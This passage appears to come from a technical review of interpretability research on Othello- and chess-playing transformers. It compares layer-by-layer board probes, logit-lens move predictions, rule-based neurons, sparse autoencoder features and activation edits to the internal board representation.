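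Another model learned both Othello and a game that starts from a different position and removes captured discs. When the opening moves were legal in both games, the probe for the second game's board classified about 67% of squares correctly after block 5, compared with 99% for the Othello board. Chawla and colleagues then added to the activations a direction that represents the second game. This raised the 67% to 77.4% when they added it at layer 2 and to 75.8% at layer 3. The activations in the early blocks therefore affect which board the middle blocks produce.

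These models also had to tell two games apart, and Chawla and colleagues trained each of them only once, so the exact block may not carry over to Othello-GPT. The sequence is consistent with Othello-GPT's profile, in which most of the improvement comes before block 5.

### Why a deeper chess model might take longer

Karvonen's 16-block chess model takes 12 blocks to match the board accuracy that his 8-block model reaches after 6. Any explanation is conjecture for now, because the evidence above about heads and neurons all comes from Othello models.

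The training loss depends only on the predicted character, so completing the board after block 6 rather than block 12 does not lower it, provided enough blocks remain to choose a move. Small corrections spread over many blocks may also be easier for the optimiser to find than large ones in a few.

The deeper model might also do more computation, since its final board is more accurate and longer chains of dependent moves may need the extra rounds. In PGN, "Nf3" gives the piece now on f3, but the network has to work out which square the knight left, and this can depend on earlier moves, as an Othello flip does. Extra rounds alone would not explain the delay, because a deeper model that began with the same steps and then added corrections should match the shallow model after block 6 and improve from there.

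The two explanations make different predictions for easy squares, such as those where a piece has just arrived and the record names it. If the deeper model spreads all its work over more blocks, even these squares should become readable later than in the shallow model. If it uses the extra blocks only for difficult cases, they should become readable at the same block in both models.

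## How the late layers turn the board into move predictions

After block 5 of Othello-GPT, a linear probe misreads fewer than one square per board, but about one in twenty moves predicted from that block's output would be illegal. The last three blocks lower this rate to about one in a thousand, while the probe's accuracy improves only slightly.

### Reading the moves before the last block

The output matrix U normally receives only the vector that the last block leaves behind. Earlier vectors have the same 512 numbers, so a researcher can apply the matrix to them as well. This method, known as the logit lens, computes the scores

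$$U x_t^{k}$$

after every block k. They are the scores the network would give each move if the later blocks added nothing.

Nanda and colleagues applied the logit lens to Othello-GPT and counted how often the top-ranked move was illegal. The table shows their results alongside the errors of their linear board probe with relative labels.

| After block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
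| Top-ranked move illegal (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reduction from the block before (%) | – | 29 | 26 | 29 | 38 | 69 | 73 | 75 |
| Squares misread (%) | 9.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The same output matrix ranks an illegal move first 85.6% of the time when applied to the activations of an untrained network. Random guessing would give that rate if an average of eight or nine of the 60 moves were legal.

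Move predictions improve slowly at first and then quickly. Blocks 2 to 5 each remove between 26% and 38% of the remaining illegal choices, while blocks 6 and 7 each remove about 70%. The last block's 75% reduction is less certain because it compares two small, rounded numbers. Board errors shrink at a steadier rate until block 7 and then stop falling. Move prediction improves fastest when the model has almost finished computing the board, as one would expect if the late blocks used that board to work out the legal moves.

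The logit lens alone cannot establish when a model first represents legal moves, because it detects only moves that are already in the form the output matrix needs. An earlier block could hold the same information in other directions. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) compares the lens with a linear probe trained to recognise legal moves, using a model that navigates streets. At layer 20, the probe has an F1 score of 0.997 and the lens 0.962. The two agree from layer 28 on, so the lens makes the legal moves seem to appear later than they do.

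Othello-GPT probably has a similar gap. The one-block Othello model of Hazineh and colleagues makes legal moves about 95% of the time, whereas the top move after Othello-GPT's first block is legal only 78.5% of the time. A single block can evidently do better when it is trained to feed the output matrix directly. Training an eight-block network doesn't require the first block to put its information in a form the output matrix can use.

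The first and third rows of the table also measure tasks of different difficulty. The lens is correct if it ranks any one of several legal moves first, while the probe has to identify all 64 squares. The rows can show where each reading improves, but comparing 1.5% with 0.6% directly makes no sense.

### Neurons that test for a capture

An MLP neuron can test whether a move captures along one particular line, because the board is linear in the residual stream. After Black opens with f5, for example, White can play f4 because e4 is black and d4 is white. Let E, Y and M be signals that equal 1 if a square is empty, "yours" or "mine", and 0 otherwise. Then a neuron that computes

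$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(E_{f4} + Y_{e4} + M_{d4} - 2\right)$$

has the value 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 if any of them fails. Its output weights can then raise the score for f4. Othello-GPT uses a smooth version of ReLU and its signals are not exactly 0 or 1, but the principle is the same.

One neuron of this kind covers only one pattern. A corner move can be legal in 18 ways, since a capture can run in three directions and take one to six discs in each. The network therefore needs many such neurons, or neurons that respond to several patterns for the same move.

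*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* finds most of the rule-based neurons in blocks 6 and 7, while earlier work that it builds on found them in blocks 5 to 7. Blocks 6 and 7 are also the first in which illegal choices under the logit lens fall by about 70% per block. Removing the rule-based neurons or fixing them at their average activation made the network predict far fewer legal moves, and the damage was greatest in these two blocks. Replacing the neurons with the decision trees that describe them kept accuracy high.

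A finer test checked whether the neurons respond to particular lines. For each playable square, the study chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. It set the neurons for one pattern to zero and measured how much the move's probability fell in two groups of positions. Of the two patterns, the target positions contained only the one whose neurons were set to zero, and the control positions contained only the other.

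| Effect on the move, 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area | Target positions | Control positions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The last row shows a tenfold difference, but the average fall is only twice as large in the target positions. Even in those positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. The neurons clearly contribute to the right moves, but other neurons or mechanisms must supply much of the same information. The results were also weaker for the 12 squares around the centre, where neurons seem to be less specialised.

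If each of these tests raised a move's score by the same amount, a move that captured along two lines would get twice the boost of a move that captured along one. But all legal moves are equally likely in random games, so some part of the network, possibly block 8, has to even out the scores. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* leaves block 8 out of its replacement experiments because it appears to clean up the output and doesn't follow simple rules. By then the top-ranked move is already legal 99.6% of the time, so most of the remaining work is probably adjusting the probabilities of the other moves.

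Reading the board doesn't remove it from the residual stream, so these tests offer no immediate reason for it to become harder to read.

### Legal moves before a complete board

Later in the game, the model no longer reliably computes the board before the moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest block after which their linear probe got all 64 squares right, and the earliest block after which the logit lens got the moves right. They counted the moves as right only if, in a position with N legal moves, the N highest-scoring moves were all legal, which is stricter than checking only the top-ranked move.

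From about move 30, the predicted moves are often correct at an earlier block than the probe's reading of the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. The share of positions where the probe doesn't get the whole board right at any block also grows. In the first few moves, the board and the moves sometimes both become correct after block 1, possibly because the network has memorised the few common openings.

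The comparison is stricter for the board than for the moves. A single misread disc makes the board count as incomplete, even if that disc doesn't affect which moves are legal. In the extreme case, after 59 moves of a full-length game, only one square is empty, so the network can predict the last move from occupancy alone, which it has almost completely computed in block 1. The probe would still have to identify the owners of all 63 discs to get the board right.

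Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser tests of the board. One required only 90% of the squares to be correct, which allows six mistakes. The other required only the "minimum set", the squares that make each legal move playable. For f4 in the opening above, these are f4, e4 and d4. In both tests, the moves still often came before the board in endgames. The minimum set is a generous test because it leaves out the squares that the network would need to rule out illegal moves. So an overly strict test of the board can't explain the whole result.

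The network may have a simpler way of finding moves in the endgame, when most squares are full and the remaining empty ones are more likely to be legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may combine "empty" with simple facts, such as whether the player's own discs surround a square or whether the square lies on the border. But changing the represented board still changes the predicted moves in endgames, so the network still uses the board.

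They offer two explanations for this combination. The network may contain several circuits for predicting moves, one that uses the full board and others that take shortcuts. Or it may make a rough prediction with simple rules in the early blocks and use the board to refine it in the late blocks. Removing the flanking neurons separately for early and late stages of the game could help distinguish these explanations. The damage should be much smaller after move 30 if shortcuts are enough in endgames, but should remain large if the late blocks still have to correct the rough prediction.

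Nanda and colleagues also leave open why the network's board becomes less accurate late in the game. The network may not need a perfect board when shortcuts work, or it may have learned the shortcuts because computing the board was difficult. The finished network can't show which explanation is right, but copies saved during training could show whether the shortcuts or the endgame errors came first.

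Endgames may also affect the drop in board-reading accuracy in the late layers. If the last block disturbs the board representation mainly in positions where the moves no longer depend on the whole board, most of the drop should come from positions after move 30. Measuring accuracy at each layer separately for early and late positions would show whether this happens.

### Why the board might become harder to read

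A probe's accuracy could fall near the output for four reasons. The last blocks could overwrite the board, convert it into a list of legal squares, or add so much information about moves that the board becomes hard to separate out. The board could also still be fully present, and the drop in accuracy could come from the probe or its labels.

Othello-GPT keeps most of the board information in its late layers. With relative labels, the linear probe of Cao and colleagues still gets 99.43% of the squares right after block 8. The network doesn't need to overwrite this information to make room for move predictions. Its output matrix has 61 rows, one for each of the 60 playable squares and one for a pass, which never occurs in the game records. The move scores therefore depend on at most 61 independent directions in the 512-dimensional residual stream. The network can store information in the remaining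 directions, of which there are at least 451, without directly changing any move's score.

The board fits easily into the activations' 512 dimensions. A linear probe needs at most two directions per square, or 128 for the whole board, because the softmax over three states depends only on the differences between their scores. The tensor product probe first reduces the activations to 104 numbers and still gets 99.2% of the squares right after block 6. Together, 61 directions for the moves and 104 for the board would take up less than a third of the 512 dimensions.

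The rescaling step before the output matrix mildly favors removing board information. A transformer of this type rescales the vector to a standard size, so any board information left in it shrinks the differences between move scores. But the network can compensate with larger move signals or larger weights in the output matrix, so it doesn't have to erase the board information.

The late blocks must add information about legal moves while leaving the board in place. A list of legal moves shows that those squares are empty and that a disc placed on each would capture in some direction. It leaves the owners of many discs undetermined, so a vector that held only this list could not support 99.43% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also found that the directions of their board probes are similar across layers, which suggests that the network keeps the board in much the same form.

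### When space is tighter

Crowding is more plausible in a smaller network. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) trained a six-block transformer of width 128 on random games of six-by-six Othello. With relative labels, a linear probe classified 79.0% of the squares correctly after block 1, 98.0% after block 5 and 96.8% after block 6. The average number of wrong squares on the 36-square board therefore rises from about 0.7 to 1.2 in the last block.

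This fall of 1.2 percentage points is more than ten times as large as the fall in Othello-GPT with the same type of probe and labels. A nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by at most half a point, so it still does worse after block 6 than the linear probe does after block 5. Using a linear probe therefore doesn't explain the whole fall.

Zhang suggests that the final layer begins to specialise in predicting moves and represents the board less clearly as a result, but does not test this. The suggestion is consistent with the limited space in the smaller network, which has 39 output tokens: 36 squares, a pass, and markers for the start and end of a game. If the board needs two directions per square, the moves and the board could together take up 111 of the 128 dimensions. The same calculation for Othello-GPT gives 189 of 512.

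These totals fit, so even the smaller network doesn't have to erase the board. But it has only 17 dimensions left for everything else, such as the move number or the discs that have just flipped. Some of these signals would probably overlap, making them harder to separate with a probe. The two networks also differ in depth, board size, attention design and training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Training the same network at widths of 128, 256 and 512 would be a better test. If crowding causes the fall, the fall should shrink as the network gets wider.

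### What the labels suggest about block 8

This crowding doesn't explain the larger fall in Othello-GPT, where the accuracy of Li and colleagues' absolute nonlinear probe drops to 95.4% after block 8. Ownership is still readable there, so the drop probably comes from the turn signal or from how the probe combines it with ownership.

A weaker turn signal in the last block would make sense. The early blocks have to distinguish one player's moves from the other's, but by the end, "mine" and "yours" are enough to determine the legal moves, whichever color is "mine". Training therefore doesn't reward the last block for keeping the turn easy to read.

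If the absolute probe gets the turn wrong, it gets the colour of every disc wrong, and discs fill about 53% of the board on average. After block 8, its error rate is about four percentage points higher than the relative probe's, and getting the turn wrong in only about 8% of positions would account for the difference. After block 7, about 2% of positions would be enough.

Alternatively, the turn may be as easy to read as before but harder to combine with ownership. The nonlinear probe has to multiply the two using a limited number of hidden units. If block 8 adds large signals for the moves, they could interfere with that multiplication even though a linear probe can still read ownership alone.

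Both accounts are inferred from comparing two studies that used different probes and training procedures. The most direct test would be to train a probe after every block to predict whose turn it is, with labels from replayed games so that forfeits count correctly. Neither Nanda and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report turn-probe accuracy for every block. If that accuracy fell to about 92% after block 8, a weaker turn signal would be enough to explain the drop.

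If a probe could still read the turn almost perfectly, one could multiply its answer by the relative probe's answer for each disc. An accuracy near 99% for black and white would show that the information was still there and that the nonlinear probe had failed to combine it. One could also train the same nonlinear probe with relative labels. These don't require the turn, so if accuracy still dropped to about 95% after block 8, the cause would be how the probe was fitted.

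This explanation covers only the Othello-GPT trained on random games. The championship model and the chess model of Davis and colleagues could still have lost some of their board information near the output.

### Sparse features at different depths

Sparse autoencoders provide another way to study the late layers because they are trained to find individual features without board labels. Researchers have reported features for single squares mostly from early and middle layers. Du and colleagues, for example, reported them after blocks 1, 2 and 4.

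This pattern partly reflects which layers researchers studied. Cao and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on activations after block 6 of Othello-GPT, where the board probe is accurate. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* also mainly used activations after block 6 of its chess model. Neither study can therefore show whether square features become rarer near the output.

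Zhang studied every block of the six-by-six model. For each autoencoder feature, a decision tree used about 700 yes-or-no facts about the board and the move record to predict when the feature was active. A high F1 score means a simple set of questions describes the feature well.

| After block | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | Share above 0.99 | Share above 0.90 | Features active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
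| 1 | 617 | 221 | 36% | 50% | 29.7 |
| 2 | 714 | 201 | 28% | 61% | 45.4 |
| 3 | 663 | 137 | 21% | 64% | 37.4 |
| 4 | 351 | 54 | 15% | 64% | 24.0 |
| 5 | 460 | 47 | 10% | 59% | 22.9 |
| 6 | 4,108 | 280 | 7% | 43% | 256.1 |

Zhang emphasises that the share of almost perfectly described features declines with depth, but this pattern depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.90, the share is highest after blocks 3 and 4. The number of features above 0.99 is largest after the last block, because that block has many more features. The clearest change in the table is that the code becomes much denser at the end, with more than ten times as many features active at once as after block 5.

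The simplest early features also describe the move record more than the board. Several are active until someone plays on a particular square, which signals to later blocks that the square is still empty. Zhang's block 5 examples include a feature for an opposing disc on a particular square. It comes from a transcoder, a sparse model that imitates an MLP instead of describing the residual stream. This order fits how the network builds the board, with occupancy first and reliable ownership later, but a few chosen examples can't show how common each kind of feature is.

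The training method makes the last block especially hard to interpret. Zhang trained each autoencoder to preserve the network's next-move predictions and did not separately require it to reconstruct the activations. An autoencoder placed after an early block has to keep board information because later blocks will use it. After the last block, only the output matrix remains, so the autoencoder can discard everything that doesn't affect the move scores. It could therefore lack square features even if the activations still represented the board perfectly.

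The list of facts may also favour the early blocks. It includes the number of legal moves and how they are distributed over the board, but Zhang describes no entry for whether a particular square is legal. A feature that simply means "f4 is legal" would therefore need a complicated tree that checks many lines of discs. Zhang concludes that missing descriptions limit the results more than the decision trees do, since more powerful classifiers explained few additional features. Adding the legality of each square to the list would show whether the late features are really complex.

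### Player skill in chess

Karvonen's probes for player skill are most accurate after the last block, unlike his board probes. Strong and weak players often choose different moves from the same position, so an estimate of skill can still change the prediction at the end of the network. Estimating skill would not help Othello-GPT predict moves in its random training games.

The contrast between the board and skill fits the idea that information stays readable while the prediction still depends on it. But skill is also much simpler to store. Karvonen's probe separates only two groups of players, which requires a single direction, while a chess board has 64 squares with 13 possible states each. Crowding near the output could therefore affect the board more than skill even if the network used both.

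## Editing the board at each layer to see where it is used

In the eight-block Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues, a linear probe reads 99.5% of the squares correctly after each of the last three blocks. But when they changed the represented board after block 7 or block 8, this did not seem to affect the network's next move.

### Why readable information may be unused

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, split a network at a chosen layer into two functions. The function f₁ turns the input into activations, and f₂ turns those activations into the output:

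$$f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$$

A probe's accuracy depends only on f₁, so it would be just as high if f₂ ignored the board. A probe can also read information just because it can be computed from something else the network stores. For example, Othello's previous board can be computed from the current board, the latest move and the discs it flipped.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports a possible case of unused information in networks trained on simplified versions of Othello. In a version where discs never flip, a single probe decodes the board at every move, but adding the probe's directions to the activations fails to steer the predicted moves. With the standard rules, every editing method in the study works. Every edit fails in one version, and the study's explanation is that the network can predict the moves without representing a disc's colour separately from its square.

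An edit tests f₂. The researcher changes the activations to represent a different board, runs the remaining blocks, and checks whether the predicted moves fit the new board. The move record stays the same, so any difference in the output must come from the edit.

### Two ways to change a square

Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probe to edit Othello-GPT. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations x until the probe reported the altered board B′. Each step moves x in the direction that lowers the probe's cross-entropy:

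$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}\left(p(x), B'\right)}{\partial x}$$

Here α sets the size of the step. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and edited only the vector at the latest move. The vectors at earlier moves still encoded the old board, and later attention heads could copy from them. To counter this, they repeated the edit after every block from a chosen starting block to the last.

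Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition. Let w be the linear probe's weight vector for state c on square i. After each block, they computed

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{i,c}$$

For example, adding the "mine" direction for f4 makes an opposing disc there look like the current player's own, while adding the "empty" direction erases the disc.

The two methods are closely related. For a linear probe, the gradient step works out to

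$$x' = x + \alpha\left(w_{i,c} - \sum_{b} p_{i,b}\, w_{i,b}\right)$$

where p is the probability the probe currently gives to each state b. If the probe is certain that the disc is "yours" and the target is "mine", the step adds the "mine" direction and subtracts the "yours" direction. The bracket shrinks towards zero as the probe accepts the new state, so gradient steps stop by themselves. With a fixed addition, the researcher has to choose the strength in advance. Lee and colleagues first scale each direction to length one, so that α means the same for every square.

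Both Othello groups scored their edits the same way. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors.

Lee and colleagues require the target board to be legal and to have a different set of legal moves from the original board. Without the second condition, an edit that did nothing could get a perfect score.

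### Edits to Othello networks

Li and colleagues got their best result when they started editing after block 4 and continued through block 8. On 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a legal game, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without an edit. The average number of illegal moves per position fell from 1.34 to 0.06, so at least 94% of the positions had no errors. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

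An appendix to the same paper lists layer 5 as the best starting point but reports a score of 0.22 there, which is worse than 0.12. The appendix also reports an attempt to protect the other 63 squares by penalising changes to them. Only one of the nine penalty strengths improved on 0.22, and only slightly, to 0.19. Both starting points come well before block 7, where the nonlinear probe reads the board best.

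According to Li and colleagues, starting the edits earlier is risky because the shallow layers don't yet have a reliable board, and starting very late leaves the network too little computation to adapt. But each edit continues to the last block, so the scores don't separate the effect of the change after block 4 from the effect of the four changes that followed.

When Nanda and colleagues edited the board at every block to flip a disc, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. When they erased a disc, average errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. When they varied which blocks they edited, the predictions changed only if the edits covered enough blocks.

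Hazineh and colleagues used a different test to measure one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, gave the network one of them, and changed its activations after a single block to represent the board that the other move would have produced. If the later blocks used the new board, the network's scores should resemble its scores after the other move. They measured this resemblance with cosine similarity and averaged it over 50 games.

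The edits worked mostly in the middle blocks and early in the game. In one game shown in detail, changing a single disc after block 6 raised a move's score when the change made the move legal and lowered it when the change made the move illegal. Edits after blocks 7 and 8 had no visible effect.

This test has an advantage over flipping an arbitrary disc. Both possible moves follow the same earlier moves, so the vectors at earlier positions are consistent with either board. Attention to these positions can't restore a board that contradicts the edit, so attention to them is unlikely to explain the failure after block 7.

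The weak results late in the game seem to conflict with those of Nanda and colleagues, who reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112 on 1,000 positions after move 30. But they edited every block, while Hazineh and colleagues edited only one. If the network has simpler ways to find legal moves in endgames, editing one block may not be enough to override them, while repeated edits are enough.

Hazineh and colleagues also report that their one-block network doesn't use its board to choose moves, although a probe reads about 91% of the squares. This conclusion is uncertain because the block's MLP might have used a partial board. An edit made after the block would miss that use, since the activations then go straight to the output matrix. The four-block network with one attention head per block responded to edits much as the eight-block network did.

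### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen had his chess models choose a move, then deleted the piece they were about to move from their internal board. To delete a white pawn on c2, for example, he subtracted the probe's "my pawn" direction for c2 from the residual stream. He then sampled five new moves and checked whether they were legal without the pawn. In 5,000 test positions, the unedited 8-block model made moves that were legal without the deleted piece 41.0% of the time. Most of its illegal moves were attempts to move that piece.

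That 41.0% is the right baseline for his edits to single blocks. The last column of the table gives the change as a share of the 59 points between the baseline and a perfect score.

| Edited after block | Legal moves on the altered board (%) | Difference from no edit (points) | Share of possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 | −56 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 | −31 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 | 11 |
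| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 | 55 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 | 75 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 | 61 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 | 27 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 | 3 |

The 42.5% for block 8 is close to the score with no edit, so the edit there does almost nothing. Edits after blocks 1 and 2 make the model play far more illegal moves than it does without an edit. Editing several blocks at once raised the score to 90.4%, only about five points above the single edit after block 5. In the 16-block model, the best combination scored 92.0%, compared with 40.5% without an edit, and did not include the last two blocks.

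An edit could pass this test just by stopping the model from moving the deleted piece, since most moves by other pieces stay legal. But Karvonen also checked the edited model's moves against the original board. For the 8-block model, 90.4% of moves were legal on the altered board and only 81.8% on the original. So at least 8.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone, such as another piece's move onto its square. The later blocks must have used the altered board to find these moves.

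Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on their 12-block model and scored it by the "legal move probability mass". This is the total probability that the model gives to next tokens that can form part of a legal move on board B:

$$P(\text{legal} \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} p(v)$$

G_B is the set of those tokens. After the researchers removed the piece that the model's top choice would have moved, the average was 0.888 on the altered board, compared with 0.410 without an edit. The model's top choice changed in 99.95% of cases.

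Edits to the embedding or after block 1 had very little effect. Edits became effective at block 3, worked best from there to block 7, and then grew weaker. Their effectiveness does not track probe accuracy. The probe reads only 90% of the squares correctly after block 3, where edits work well, but 94% after block 12, where they work less well.

| Network | Board easiest to read after | Edits work best | Latest edits |
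|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues | block 7 | starting after block 4 | too little computation left |
| Othello, Hazineh and colleagues | blocks 6–8 | in the middle blocks | no visible effect after blocks 7 and 8 |
| Chess, 8 blocks, Karvonen | block 6 | after block 5 | 1.5 points above no edit |
| Chess, 12 blocks, Davis and colleagues | blocks 7–8 | after blocks 3–7 | weaker after block 7 |

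### Too few blocks to recompute the moves

An edit can change the move scores directly, through the output matrix, or indirectly, by changing what the later blocks add. Suppose a researcher adds a vector δ after block k, and this changes the output of each later block j by Δ_j. Leaving out the final rescaling, the scores change by

$$\Delta\,\text{scores} = U\delta + U\sum_{j=k+1}^{L} \Delta_j$$

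An edit made after the last block changes the move scores only through the direct term Uδ. There is no reason to expect a direction that means "the disc on e4 is mine" to line up with the scores of the right moves, because earlier blocks run the capture tests needed to work out which moves the disc makes legal. By the last block, they have already run those tests on the old board and do not run them again.

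The moves computed by earlier blocks also stay in the residual stream, and in Othello-GPT they are almost complete after block 7. For an edit at that depth to work, block 8 alone would have to cancel the moves that are illegal on the edited board and add the newly legal ones.

In Karvonen's results, an edit has less effect when fewer blocks follow it. The model achieves 75% of the possible gain with three blocks left after the edit, 61% with two, 27% with one and 3% with none. The lack of remaining blocks also explains why edits stop working in the network of Hazineh and colleagues. A less readable board can't be the reason, because the probe reads the board equally well after blocks 6, 7 and 8.

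The evidence suggests that an edit works only if the network already represents the board accurately enough for the edit to have a clear meaning, and enough blocks remain to act on it. Davis and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the best place to edit is the layer where the network first establishes the information, but their edits work well over five blocks, during which probe accuracy rises from 90% to 95%.

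### When later blocks restore the old board

Edits can also fail because the network undoes them. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on c4 after the fifth layer. The probe decoded the new colour immediately after the edit, but one block later it decoded the old colour again. When they repeated the edit after later layers, the network stopped changing the disc back.

The old board could return in several ways. Attention heads can copy it from earlier positions, as Li and colleagues expected. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later blocks may also use information that earlier blocks left in the residual stream at the edited position. They also mention the "Hydra effect", in which later parts of a language model compensate for a change to earlier parts.

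Editing the earlier positions as well could help distinguish these explanations. This should stop the old board from returning if it comes from those positions, but not if it comes from information left over at the same position. In either case, Othello-GPT wouldn't need a special mechanism for repairing damage, because its middle blocks normally use the move record to correct the board and would correct an edited disc in the same way.

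Restoration of the old board is mainly a problem for early edits, since more blocks follow them. It can't explain why an edit fails after the last block, because no blocks remain to restore the board. Late edits also leave fewer blocks to work out the new moves, so the two problems together favour edits in the middle of the network.

### Edit strength and unnatural activations

An edit can be too weak to have any effect or so strong that it breaks the network, so comparing blocks is fair only if each is edited at a suitable strength. Karvonen found that single-block edits need a larger strength than edits to several blocks. He didn't search exhaustively for the best strengths, and he can't have found them for the first two blocks, because his scores there are below the 41.0% that an edit of zero strength would have scored. The harm done by early edits may therefore be due more to their strength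 than to how the network uses the board in those blocks.

Strength also limits the best scores. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for every move and kept one that worked, about 98% of moves were legal. This is an upper limit, since he used the outcome to pick the strength. He also tried setting the strength s so that the probe's score for the deleted piece fell to a fixed target t:

$$s = \frac{x \cdot w - t}{v \cdot w}$$

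Here w is the probe's direction and v is the vector he subtracted. With a target of −10, this did one to two percentage points worse than using the same strength everywhere.

Davis and colleagues used one rule for all blocks. They gave each edit half the length that the activation vector has after the network's rescaling step:

$$x' = x + 0.5\,\lVert \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert\, \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

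The vector u is the negative of the probe's direction for the piece. Rescaled vectors have similar lengths at every depth, but in many transformers the residual stream grows longer with depth. If it does here, the same edit is relatively weaker in later blocks, which could explain part of the decline after block 7. Trying several edit strengths at each block would show how much of the decline this explains.

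A strong edit can also produce a vector unlike any that the network computes in a real game. As a control, Davis and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as their edits. The model's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. But in 768 dimensions, a random vector's typical cosine similarity with a given direction is only about 1/√768, or 0.04, so it barely changes the signals that the later blocks use. A stricter control would add an equally long probe direction for a different piece or square.

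Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game, which suggests that Othello-GPT can handle some unusual activations. But an edit can affect more than its target. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less certain. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight blocks of their Othello networks, and warn that doing so may change the activations more than necessary.

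Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, that a probe learns whatever direction best separates the labels, which may not be the direction the network uses for its predictions. They instead change the activations along the gradient of the network's own output to raise the probability of a chosen continuation. They score each edit on completeness (whether the intended property changed) and selectivity (whether other properties stayed the same).

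The two scores would be useful for board edits, but the output-based method would be a poor way to locate the board. After the last block, this method could raise the score of any move directly through the output matrix, and the edit would then succeed without involving the board.

### Late edits that do change the output

Some late edits have large effects in other networks. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a 28-layer language model trained with reinforcement learning. The study used 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, and replaced the whole activation vector at the answer position with the one from the paired board. With the replacement at layer 25, the model chose the paired board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a replacement and 12 with a vector from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 didn't change the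 model's behaviour.

This is almost the reverse of the pattern in the small game networks, but the edit is also different. A whole vector from layer 25 can carry both the board and a move the model has already chosen, so the later layers may have nothing to recompute. At the earlier layers, the model could still get the original board from the positions the researchers left unchanged.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used probe directions to edit an eight-layer transformer (L0 to L7) that predicts placements on a board. An edit lowered the target placement's score by an average of 24.8 at L4 and 19.2 at L7, where it changed the top choice in 99.3% of cases. But the new top choice was valid in only 60.7% of cases at L7, compared with 76.3% at L3. A late edit can evidently block a particular answer while leaving the network less able to find a valid replacement.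 Edit scores should therefore include whether the new moves are legal, as the Othello score does.

### What a failed late edit can prove

If an edit fails at one block but works at another with a suitable strength, the output depends less on that probe direction at the block where the edit fails. This result applies only to one direction, at one depth and one position. A probe can still read the board there, and earlier blocks may already have used it to choose the move.

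A failed edit doesn't show that the later blocks ignore the board, since a different editing method might succeed. Davis and colleagues also edited their chess model with directions from sparse autoencoders, but the legal probability stayed close to the 41.0% measured without an edit. Ordinary probe directions worked on the same network. In the flip-free Othello variant where adding probe directions failed, *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* still flipped single discs with a learned map from boards to activations, but only when it fitted the map to a single move number.

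Reading the board again after each later block would make a failed edit more informative. The next table gives a possible interpretation of each outcome when at least one block follows the edit.

| Board read after later blocks | Predicted moves | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| old | fit the old board | later blocks restored the board |
| new | fit the old board | too few blocks remain, or they don't use this board |
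| new | fit the new board | later blocks use the edited board |
| unclear | fit neither board | the edit damaged other information |

The second row has two possible explanations. One way to tell them apart is to edit the same network at an earlier block and repeat the edit so that the old board can't return. If the moves then follow the new board, the network uses the board, and the late edit came after it had mostly finished doing so. If the moves still fit the old board at every block and every reasonable edit strength, the readable board is probably a by-product.
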